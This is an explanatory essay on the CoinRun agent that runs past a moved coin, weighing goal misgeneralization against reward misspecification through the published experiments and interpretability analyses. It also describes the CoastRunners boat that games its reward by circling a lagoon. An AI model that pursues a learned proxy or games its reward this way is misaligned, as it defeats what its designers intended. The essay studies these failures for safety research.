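# Goal misgeneralization or faulty reward? Classifying the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

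## The game, the reward and the two competing labels

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers at OpenAI built to test artificial agents. A character starts at the left of a level, runs and jumps past hazards, and finishes by touching a coin at the far right. In 2021 a group of researchers trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin. The agent kept dodging the hazards and running to the right end of the level, often straight past the coin.

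The case has become a stock example in AI safety of a system that competently does the wrong thing. People agree less about whether the designers rewarded the right thing and the agent learned something else, or the reward was inadequate from the start. The answer affects whether an engineer would next try rewriting the reward or changing the training levels.

### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* because researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, so a high score could reflect either skill or memorization. CoinRun generates its levels procedurally, building each one from a number called a seed. With about four billion seeds available, experimenters can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on levels it has never met. Agents trained on only 100 levels solved about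 99 percent of those but about 67 percent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the better of the two networks they tried solved nearly 98 percent of new ones.

The coin sits beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. Saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth lie between the character and the coin, and any of them kills the character on contact. Touching the coin earns a fixed reward, and nothing else in the game earns any. A level ends when the character touches the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. At each timestep, the agent receives an image and picks an action.

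The standard game already puts the coin in that position. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a set of sixteen procedurally generated games. Their paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, lists what the generator varies: the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles. The coin's position is not on the list and did not need to be, because the purpose was to test whether agents cope with unfamiliar terrain. Placing coins at random would have been easy enough, and the 2018 paper has a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that does this with several coins.

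A result in the Procgen paper also suggests how much the level layout helps an agent reach the coin. To find out what score an agent can get trivially, Cobbe and colleagues trained one with its view of the game masked out. It scored 5 out of a possible 10. An episode of CoinRun gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so this agent reached the coin in roughly half the levels without seeing it.

### How the agent learns

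Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a score. The designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to every possible situation in the game, including situations that never come up in training. In CoinRun, the reward is 10 for touching the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent receives only training feedback, the reward values this function produces on the levels it plays, and never the function itself. The training procedure uses this feedback to adjust the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The trained network's rule for choosing an action from what it sees is called its policy.

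Most of the disagreement about CoinRun comes from the difference between the reward function and the training feedback. The reward function covers a coin in the middle of a level, but no training level had a coin there.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun at its hard setting. Training ran for 200 million timesteps, about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far the policy can shift in each update. In the Procgen experiments, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on old ones. An agent trained on ten times that many has very little to gain from memorizing routes, so memorization is a poor explanation for what it does when the coin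 moves.

The agent's network processes images and has no memory. Its only input at each timestep is one 64×64-pixel colour image, so the agent has no record of a coin that has scrolled off the screen.

On top of the shared image-processing layers sit two outputs. The actor gives the next action. The critic gives an estimate of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for slightly less than earlier ones:

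$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.999$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *r_t* is the reward *t* timesteps from now, and γ is the discount for each timestep of delay. CoinRun gives a reward at most once per level, so the sum has at most one nonzero term. If the agent is certain to touch the coin after *T* timesteps, the estimate should be 10 × 0.999^*T*, or about 9.5 for a coin 50 timesteps away and about 6.1 for one 500 timesteps away. Cobbe and colleagues give roughly this range of timesteps for an optimal agent to finish a level. The discount gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. Apart from that, the critic is estimating how likely the agent is to get the reward.

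The critic guides training, but it does not choose actions. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post accompanying the 2021 paper, jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) point out that the actor could in theory pick moves that the critic rates as poor. Evidence that the critic responds to coins is therefore not yet evidence that the actor steers toward them.

The trained agent reliably reaches the coin on standard levels. On displaced-coin levels, where the coin is not at the right-hand end, it generally ignores the coin and goes to the end of the level.

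The coin's position is already fixed in the ordinary CoinRun game, so the researchers got this behavior by changing only the test. The maze game in a companion experiment ordinarily places a piece of cheese at random, so there they had to change the training by fixing the cheese in one corner.

### Two labels for one failure

Koch and colleagues treat collecting the coin as the intended goal, meaning what the designers want the agent to do. On that reading, the agent has learned a proxy goal, something like going right or reaching the end, which agrees with the intended goal on every training level but can differ from it elsewhere.

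The more common label for this is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the term with CoinRun and argues that the goal is correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin.

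The rival label is reward misspecification, and the argument for it starts from the rewards the agent received. On standard levels, touching the coin and arriving at the right-hand end happen together. If the designers had instead given 10 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise, the training feedback would have been practically the same, and nothing in it could have pushed the network toward coins in particular. Some writers on alignment count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a goal. For them, a reward given only where coin and location coincide is badly specified, however sensible the rule itself seems.

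Both sides of the dispute accept that the coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin under those conditions. They reply that this is exactly what makes the problem hard, and that more realistic environments are likely to have similar proxies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, meaning that several different goals fit the training data equally well. The two camps can therefore agree on every observation and still disagree on whether "the reward" means the rule or the values the agent received. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classifies CoinRun as misgeneralization but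 also describes misspecification as often due to under-specification.

The goal-misgeneralization camp wants to distinguish CoinRun from cases where the reward function was plainly at fault. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe one such case, an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

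This is specification gaming, behaviour that scores highly on a misspecified reward while defeating its purpose. The boat differs from the CoinRun agent in two ways. It misbehaved in the same unaltered game it trained on, whereas the CoinRun agent looks faultless until someone moves the coin. The boat also collected a great deal of reward. Koch and colleagues use this second difference to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Unintended behaviour scores well under a misspecified reward, but in the failures they study, the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained to maximize.

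An earlier DeepMind test supports the same conclusion. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance measure, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. It calls a problem one of specification if the reward the agent observes differs from that measure, and one of robustness if the two match. They differ in CoastRunners, but if the performance measure in CoinRun is "collect the coin", they match there, which makes the CoinRun failure a robustness problem.

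Both tests rely on the written rule to score levels that never occurred in training. Under the alternative rule, which gives a reward of 10 for reaching the end, the agent does very well on the same displaced-coin levels. A test that takes the written part of the specification as given will not persuade someone who thinks the mistake lies in the unwritten part.

### How the failure got its name

The 2021 paper calls the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure", a term it credits to Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). It does not contain the phrase "goal misgeneralization". The partner term is "capability robustness", which an agent has if it still performs well, in new conditions, on whatever objective its behaviour reflects. The two terms distinguish an agent that loses its skills in unfamiliar surroundings from one that keeps them but applies them to the wrong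 goal.

The group avoided a third term then in use, "inner misalignment", because many readers associated it with mesa-optimization, the special case in which a trained network runs its own internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The CoinRun experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. But the group said at the time that it was not fully satisfied with "objective robustness" either, and it asked others in the field to reconsider the terminology.

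The work appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with a new author order and a new title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah and cited his own paper on the subject as forthcoming. Their conference talk uses CoinRun to illustrate two kinds of failure. Changing the contrast of the image causes a capability failure, in which the agent breaks down and pursues nothing competently. When they move the coin instead, the agent runs the level well but ends up in the wrong place.

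The new name is clearer in at least one respect. "Objective" can mean either the function that training optimizes or what the trained agent appears to pursue, so the 2021 paper used "training objective" and "behavioral objective" to distinguish them. But the new name is less neutral than the old one. Calling something a misgeneralization places the fault in how the agent extended its training to new cases. Whether the fault lies there is part of the dispute, so the name cannot be used as evidence that it does.

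### What has to be settled, and in what order

Classifying the agent requires answering five questions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, asking what is to blame for the agent's goal makes little sense until we have established that it has one.

1. Does the agent really ignore the coin? An agent running to the end of a level will touch some coins by accident, so its score needs comparing with an invisible-coin baseline: how often an agent that cannot see the coin touches it anyway. Runs in which the agent dies or gets stuck have to be counted separately.
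2. What does it head for instead? "Keep going right" and "get to the end wall" both fit a video of the agent at work, and they are different goals.
3. Does that behaviour meet a published definition of goal misgeneralization? The definitions are not identical. Shah and colleagues, for example, also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting.
4. Was the reward function wrong, or was the training feedback merely uninformative?
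5. What produced this outcome rather than a coin-seeking agent? The candidates are the training levels, the reward, and the inductive bias of the network and its training method, meaning their tendency to settle on one solution among several that fit the data.

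## Checking that the agent ignores the coin

On displaced-coin levels the agent sometimes runs past the coin and sometimes picks it up, so a video of either outcome proves little. The coin has to be somewhere the character can reach, and many such places are on the way to the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues, for example, picked a horizontal position and dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid, which can easily put it on a surface the character runs along. They spaced the possible positions a tenth of the level's length apart. When the range covers the whole level, one of the eleven positions is the right-hand end, where an agent that only runs to the end collects the coin every time it survives.

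An agent that does not respond to coins will therefore still touch many of them, and each earns the same 10 points as a coin an agent steered toward. A success rate of 60 percent could come from an agent that seeks coins clumsily, or from one that would have scored 60 percent without seeing them. To tell these apart, we need a baseline score from an agent that cannot respond to the coin but otherwise plays the same way. It is hard to remove the response to the coin without changing the rest of the agent's play. Three research groups measured the agent against three different baselines, so their numbers are not interchangeable.

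### Counting missed coins

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the end wall, then tested them, without further training, on levels where it was in a random accessible spot. They counted two kinds of failure. In goal misgeneralization, as they use the term here, the agent misses the coin and continues to the end of the level. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. The conference version of their paper describes the behaviour as consistent across ten random seeds, meaning ten training runs that start from different random numbers. They also tested a published network that other researchers had trained on ordinary CoinRun, and it too ran past any coin it did not happen to hit.

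The researchers counted missed coins on the displaced-coin levels, but they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end. The two percentages are therefore not shares of the same set of runs. The capability figure measures how often an agent fails on ordinary terrain, and only indirectly how often it dies on the way past a displaced coin.

Langosco and colleagues calculated a baseline for how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would still touch it. An agent that ignores coins completely should miss them as often as this baseline predicts, but the trained agent missed them somewhat less often.

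Taken at face value, this gap means that a few of the coins the agent touched were not accidents. Perhaps the policy gives the coin a small weight and veers toward it when the agent is nearby. But the gap could also come from the way the researchers counted. They count a run as a "miss" only if the agent reaches the end, so a run in which it dies before reaching either the coin or the end is not a miss. The paper describes the baseline by how often the policy would capture an invisible coin, but does not explain how the baseline accounts for runs that end in death.

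If an agent that cannot see coins plays 100 levels, it might touch the coin in 50, reach the end without it in 44, and die without it in 6. A baseline that counts every run without the coin as a failure would be 50 percent, but the agent's miss rate, which excludes the deaths, would be 44 percent. The agent would seem to miss fewer coins than the baseline predicts, even though the baseline describes the same agent. These figures are invented, and the actual gap may have another source, but they show that a small shortfall in misses is weak evidence that an agent is attracted to the coin.

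A visible coin could also change the agent's path without attracting it. In training, the coin comes into view only near the end wall. A coin in the middle of a level produces an image unlike any from training, and the network might respond with an extra jump or a pause. Such changes could raise or lower the number of coins the agent collects. A difference from the baseline would then show only that the coin affects the agent's moves, not that the agent moves toward coins.

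### Hiding the coin from the same agent

Shah and colleagues dealt with most of these problems by making the coin invisible and testing the same trained agents again. The agents have the same jumping skill, habits and tendency to die in both tests, so the only difference is whether they can see the coin.

The agents earned nearly identical average rewards with and without a visible coin. Each run earns either 10 or 0, so they collected the coin about as often in both cases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the agent hits coins at random on its way to the end of the level and does not navigate toward them.

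Hiding the coin also leaves the agent's surroundings mostly familiar. The coin is off the screen for most of a training level, so the network has seen mid-level terrain without a coin more often than anything else. The coin's absence is unusual only at the end wall, which the agent reaches after passing the coin's location.

Shah and colleagues replicated this result with a different kind of agent. They trained it with V-MPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, on almost 100 million generated levels, compared with Langosco and colleagues' 100,000. They also gave the network a memory, a 256-unit LSTM, which carries information from one timestep to the next. The original agent had no memory, so forgetting alone could explain why it never turned back for a coin that had scrolled off the screen. An agent with an LSTM could in principle keep track of a coin it had passed, yet Shah and colleagues'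 agents still typically ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. However, remembering a coin had no benefit during training, so the LSTM alone would not make them likely to go back for one.

Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs. From each run, they took the version of the network with the highest average reward during training and evaluated it on 1,000 episodes. Selecting versions this way makes it unlikely that they were testing half-trained agents.

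By a rough calculation, "nearly identical" results could hide an effect of up to about 0.14 points out of 10, or one to two extra coins per 100 levels, because an effect that small could be mistaken for noise. The uncertainty is greatest if the agent collects the coin in half the episodes. In that case, the average reward over ten agents with 1,000 episodes each has a standard error of about 0.05 points. The difference between two such averages, one with the coin visible and one without, has a standard error of about 0.07, and 0.14 is twice that.

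An average can also hide effects that cancel out, such as a visible coin drawing the agent in on some levels and putting it off course on others. The averages alone cannot rule this out, although it would be a coincidence for the two effects to balance so closely across ten separately trained agents. One could detect them by running each level twice, with the coin visible and then invisible, and looking for the point where the two paths diverge.

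### Comparing the agent with random moves to the right

The remaining experiment's result is the hardest of the three to interpret because its baseline was much cruder. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, as Langosco and colleagues had done, to compare with their own algorithm. They tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them.

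The baseline was a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, regardless of what was on the screen. It collected the coin 55.50 percent of the time. A trained network beat it by only 3.63 percentage points.

The trained agent collects slightly more coins than the random policy, about 1,815 more over 50,000 levels. If both policies played that many levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, less than a tenth of the gap, so the difference is not due to chance. The agent might be attracted to coins, or it might simply play better.

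Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that better play accounts for all of it, because the trained agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava and to avoid getting stuck. To collect a displaced coin, the character has to survive as far as the coin and then touch it:

$$P(\text{collects coin}) = P(\text{gets as far as coin}) \times P(\text{touches it} \mid \text{gets that far})$$

If both policies touch the same share of the coins they get to, the whole gap comes from survival. The trained agent then needs to get as far as the coin about 6.5 percent more often than the random policy (59.13 / 55.50 ≈ 1.065), for example in 80 levels out of 100 instead of 75. That is a modest requirement for an agent that has practiced dodging hazards for 200 million timesteps.

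The trained agent may survive much more often than that. If it got as far as the coin in 95 levels out of 100, and the random policy did so in 75, the trained agent would touch about 62 percent of the coins it got to, while the random policy would touch 74 percent. On these figures, which are also invented, the trained agent would be worse than random movement at hitting coins, perhaps because its long jumps over obstacles also carry it over coins. The measured gap of 3.63 points is compatible with slight attraction, no attraction or slight avoidance. The random policy differs from the trained agent in both skill and what it responds to, and a single score cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

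Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues published. One of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the baselines differ and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The 55.50 percent therefore cannot replace an invisible-coin baseline. Langosco and colleagues also plotted failures, while Armstrong and colleagues plotted successes.

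Because the totals could not settle the question, Armstrong and colleagues also looked at what the agent did in particular levels. In one, the agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin still on the screen behind it. Forgetting the coin cannot explain this, because the coin is in the current image. The agent also has no reward left to collect at the wall. One might expect an agent with even a weak tendency to approach coins to turn round here. Another agent did so in the same situation after Armstrong and colleagues trained it further on levels with displaced coins. However, the coin was always ahead of the character in training, so a tendency to approach coins from the left might not carry over to a coin behind the character.

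### Separating a missed coin from lost skill

None of this would matter much if the agent could no longer play competently when the coin was moved. An agent that dies at the first saw also fails to collect the coin, and we can't infer its goal from its low score.

Any collision is fatal, so the agent must get past every enemy and pit to reach the right-hand end. But one successful run is not enough to show skill, because some levels are easy. The agent trained with its view masked out reached the end in roughly half of the standard levels. Skill should therefore be judged by how reliably an agent reaches the end over many levels, and the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues generally did so wherever the coin was.

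*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on preventing such failures in other games, describes a full check. The researchers first score each policy on levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal coincide, to see whether it can play at all. They then score it on the proxy goal, which they never use in training, on levels where the two goals differ. A policy that has lost its skills does badly on both measures. A policy that pursues the proxy does well on the first set of levels, and on the second its proxy score stays high while its reward drops.

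The two tallies by Langosco and colleagues correspond to these checks. Capability failures on the training levels measure basic skill, and runs that miss the coin but reach the end are successes at the proxy. Moving the coin also leaves the saws, pits and enemies unchanged, so an agent that can handle the standard levels should be able to handle levels with a moved coin. The altered-contrast test in Langosco and colleagues' conference talk, however, corrupted everything the agent saw, and its play broke down.

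The standard agent sometimes plays badly. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which it stays on the left and never gets past a group of monsters, although a direct jump to the coin was possible. That run is a capability failure and should not count as evidence that the agent prefers the end of the level. The run in which the agent crosses the whole level and then jumps against the end wall should count. A tally based on reward alone would not distinguish the two runs, because in both the agent stays in one area until the 1,000 timesteps run out and earns nothing.

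### No weight or a little weight

It is still unclear whether the coin has a small influence on the agent or none. An experiment with another purpose provides some evidence. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a PPO agent on standard CoinRun and ran it on 1,000 displaced-coin levels. Whenever the agent was uncertain, an expert agent chose the next move. By one of their measures, the agent was uncertain when the probability the network gave to its most likely action fell below a threshold.

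They expected the expert to take over when a coin turned up in the middle of a level, but it rarely did. The expert most often took over at the far right wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. If an attraction to the coin competed with moving right, the network's action probabilities should tend to spread out when the coin was in view, but they seldom spread enough to trigger the handover. A very weak attraction could still stay below the threshold.

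Trinh and colleagues then trained two more networks directly on displaced-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the game image and called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features, the numbers in the next-to-last layer of its network. It called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges. These results led Trinh and colleagues to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

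That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. Calling the expert near ledges worked very well, partly because many of the displaced coins lay on ledges, so the second network could succeed without using information about the coin even if the features contained some. Training a small classifier to detect the coin from those features alone would be a direct test. Still, the result is consistent with the invisible-coin test, because if the features the agent uses to choose its actions contain little or no information about the coin, hiding it should make little difference to the score.

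A better way to look for slight weights is to make the agent choose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each pair. They summarised the choices by giving each object a score, such that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other:

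$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Ignoring an object and weighting it slightly give similar scores on this scale. A score difference of 0.2 gives a 55 percent preference. One hundred episodes could not reliably distinguish that from an even split, because the standard error is 5 percentage points. Halving the error would take about 400 episodes. Brown and Young had 276 pairs of objects, so a consistent pattern can emerge even where single comparisons are noisy.

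The corresponding CoinRun test would put the coin on a side branch and vary the length of the detour. An agent that gives the coin a little weight should take short detours more often than when the coin is invisible, but should rarely take long ones. None of the three CoinRun studies did this. They placed the coin at random, so accidental contacts make up most of the data and a small preference is hard to detect.

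The evidence is still strong enough to reject the idea that the agent seeks coins but does it badly. The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues is the strongest evidence because it changes only what the agent can see, and any effect on the number of coins collected was probably no more than one or two per 100 levels. For the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, "largely ignores the coin" is a safer description than "ignores the coin", since its miss rate was below the baseline for unclear reasons. Armstrong and colleagues' scores fit either description. Such a small weight on the coin would matter for predicting the agent's every move, but it cannot explain why the agent crosses a level full of hazards and keeps going after it passes the coin, the only thing that earns a reward.

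## Finding out what the agent heads for

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level could be following any of several rules. It might just be going right, heading for the wall at the end, or heading for the spot just in front of that wall, where the coin was in training. On a level where the coin has been moved, all three rules produce much the same route, so counting missed coins cannot show which one the agent is following.

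The first descriptions of the agent also did not distinguish between heading for the end of the level and simply moving right. In 2021 Koch and colleagues wrote that the agent had learned to reach the far right end of the level. The same paper lists CoinRun under "action space proxies", meaning that the agent replaces the reward with a simple rule about its own moves, "move right". The two would lead to different behavior if the agent could go beyond the usual end of the level, because moving right has no destination.

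### Letting the agent through the wall

In the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. A solid wall stops the character under any policy, so we learn little from seeing it arrive there. With a permeable wall, an agent heading for the wall or the coin's old position should stop or turn back, while an agent that goes right should keep going.

The actor, the output that chooses the moves, sent the agent through the wall in all 114 cases. If those cases are independent, an agent that stopped at the wall 3 percent of the time would have had about a 3 percent chance of going through all 114 times.

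The test has a gap, because an agent drawn to the wall might still overshoot it. Touching the coin ended the level in training, so the agent never had to learn to stop after arriving. But if a policy can't stop at its supposed destination, "go right" still predicts its moves better than "reach the wall" does.

The same rule, to go right and jump when something blocks the way, may also explain why the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained kept jumping against the solid end wall with the coin in view behind it. The agent would be treating the wall as one more obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent's proxy as a reward function that gives 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level. Under that function, an agent at the wall has already received all the reward it can, so the proxy doesn't explain the jumping. This is a conjecture, since it combines observations of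 agents from separate training runs.

The network that Langosco and colleagues trained has no memory, so it can recognise the old coin spot only by its surroundings, chiefly the end wall. The spot is therefore hardly a separate candidate for what that network heads for. Shah and colleagues trained agents with a memory, which could in principle have kept track of how far they had run.

### What raises the critic's estimate

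In the permeable-wall test, the critic's estimate of future reward peaked just before the wall, so the actor was moving the character away from the spot the critic rated highest. jbkjr and Langosco had pointed out that the actor's and critic's outputs could in theory diverge in this way.

Such an estimate would have been correct on the training levels, where a character just in front of the wall was about to touch the coin, so the peak alone does not show what the critic responds to. Langosco and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin, at different stages of the level. Reaching the end of the level had a large effect on the estimates, while the presence of the coin had no discernible effect.

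Training mostly included two of the four combinations of position and coin: the middle of a level without a coin, and the end of a level with one. A critic that relied on the coin would give a high estimate for a coin in the middle and a low one for an end without a coin. A critic that relied on the end of the level would do the opposite. A critic that needed both cues would give a high estimate only for a coin at the end. The results fit a critic that relies on the end of the level.

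That critic's value estimates are badly wrong on levels where the coin has been moved. If the agent reaches the end of the level and the coin isn't there, an agent that never turns back can earn no more reward, so the estimate should fall to nearly zero. But training never penalized this error.

Comparing the critic's outputs between images also avoids having to interpret a single estimate, which would be hard because Langosco and colleagues normalized rewards during training, so the raw outputs are not in game points. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the wall from that of the other scenery at the end of a level. Drawing a copy of the wall in the middle of a level would separate them.

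### Reading attribution maps

Attribution maps are a way of asking which parts of an image influence a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made theirs by calculating how much the critic's estimate *V* would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and averaging over the three colour channels:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_{ijc}}$$

Here *x_ijc* is the brightness of colour *c* at the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. They then divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it, so that influential regions show up as coloured patches over the game image.

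On both training and test levels, the maps had large values at the end wall and, occasionally, at the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the wall appears to affect the critic's output more than the coin does, but that the coin might still have some effect.

The sign of the values was often hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw can kill the character, but it sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. They therefore considered only the size of each value, so a strong patch on the coin could reflect either a positive or a negative influence. The maps are also hard to compare with one another because each is divided by its own maximum. This scales the strongest pixel to 1 or −1 whether the critic is reacting sharply to the image or barely at all.

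The calculation also measures only the effect of a tiny change in brightness, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing an object. Suppose the critic's response to a coin levels off once the coin is clearly visible. Making the coin slightly brighter would then barely change the estimate, so the map would be blank there, even though deleting the coin would lower the estimate. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of maze agents, cites work by Atrey and colleagues for the point that such maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that researchers should also run counterfactual experiments. The 950-image comparison is an experiment of that kind, so it deserves more weight than the maps, which agree with it.

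The maze study also gives a reason not to take "end wall" too literally. Its agents seemed to prefer certain shapes, but the preference came from the colour channel each network happened to use to detect its goal. The critic in CoinRun may similarly respond to a small pattern of pixels that people would never pick out and that usually appears where the wall does.

### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

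An earlier study of a CoinRun agent had seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined a network they had trained on the ordinary game for about 2 billion timesteps. It failed only about one level in 200. They found a feature in the network that detected coins, and found that coins usually raised the critic's estimate.

Hilton and colleagues started from the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the layers that process the image. At this depth, the network has combined pixels into patterns that correspond roughly to objects. They used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the layer's many channels to a few features, then labelled each feature by looking at the patches of game images that activated it most strongly. One feature's patches showed coins, and others showed buzzsaws or enemies.

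They then divided the critic's estimate among these features. If *a* stands for the layer's activations and *F* for the part of the network that turns them into an estimate, each activation receives the credit

$$\text{credit}(a) = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The formula turns the layer up gradually from zero to its actual activity and adds up each activation's effect along the way. The credits sum to *F(a)* − *F*(0), so they account for the whole estimate above a fixed baseline. This makes the method less vulnerable to the levelling-off problem than a single gradient.

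One error by the network shows the effect of the coin feature. The network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. The critic's estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single timestep.

Yet the same published network also ran past displaced coins. Hilton and colleagues had already identified one reason why a coin's credit on ordinary levels can mislead, which is that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both divisions give the same estimates on every training level, so training does little to favor either, even though the coin's credit is three times as large in the second.

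### When the coin moves

jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with displaced coins. The coin now generally received no positive credit at all. The features changed too. On ordinary levels one feature had clearly picked out coins, but on the altered levels several features included many coins, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None of them seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive": the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they could not tell exactly how.

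The researchers found it more informative to follow the critic's estimate through one complete run. They thought the estimate might have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall. One run is weak evidence, but the later comparison of 950 images gave the same result.

Hilton replied to the post with several objections, two of them serious, to its analysis of the agent's features. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

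The analysis had mixed two versions of the game. Hilton's network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the displaced-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks two grey squares in the top left corner of the image. Those squares show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, and a network without memory has no other direct way to tell how fast it is moving. The coin feature also responded strongly to the square that indicates full speed to the right, so its weaker performance on the displaced-coin levels could come partly from that square's absence. Hilton pointed out that his team had published networks for both versions, so anyone could test this.

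The other serious objection was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels twice, once to select the most important features and again to measure the credit those features received. If the coin feature still had some influence on those levels, but less than before, the selection step could have dropped it from the list and made it seem to have vanished. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring their credit on the altered ones.

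He also noted that even a real drop in credit could have two causes. The lower part of the network might fail to detect the coin in its new surroundings, or it might detect the coin but the upper part might give it less weight. He thought both were probably happening. The difference matters for the diagnosis because the agent partly fails to see the coin only in the first case.

Hilton's last point weakens the finding that several features contained coins. The method displays only the images that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can have coins in most of its examples even if it usually responds to something else. His own team's network had a feature whose examples all showed buzzsaws, although it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

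Given these objections, the feature analysis cannot settle whether the network fails to detect a displaced coin. The objections do not affect the permeable-wall test or the comparison of images, because neither depends on choosing or labelling features.

### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Together, the tests show that the actor goes right and the critic predicts reward near the end wall. Both take their input from the same image-processing layers, so the mismatch must arise in how each uses it.

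The mismatch is less strange because the two outputs serve different functions. For the actor, moving right while avoiding hazards worked on every training level, regardless of the distance to the end. The critic's estimates had to account for that distance to be accurate, because each timestep of delay reduces the discounted value of the reward. Estimating the distance required a landmark, and the wall worked as well as the coin.

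The question "What is the agent's goal?" therefore has no single answer. The actor determines where the character goes, while the critic's proxy affects what the network would learn next, because the critic guides training. If training resumed on displaced-coin levels, the critic would at first count an approach to the end wall as progress, and training would have to correct that mistake as well as the actor's habit. The critic's proxy would also affect behavior directly in a program that chose its moves by going wherever the same critic's estimate was highest. That program would tend to stop in front of the permeable wall instead of running through it.

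*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The paper concludes that the agent of Shah and colleagues did not intend to get the coin, since guaranteeing the coin would not change its course. The same test can be applied to the wall. Once the character has reached a permeable wall, that outcome is secured, but the actor keeps going right, so by this standard it did not intend to reach the wall either. Whether "go right" then counts as a goal depends on the definition one adopts.

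### From detecting a coin to pursuing it

The coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found is evidence only that their network detected coins. To affect the agent's path, that information would also have to reach the actor and influence its output.

Hilton's team found the coin feature in a middle layer, while Trinh and colleagues, who used the next-to-last layer, suggested that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin. They could both be right if a network detects coins early on and discards the information before choosing a move. But the two groups studied different networks, so this remains a possibility to test.

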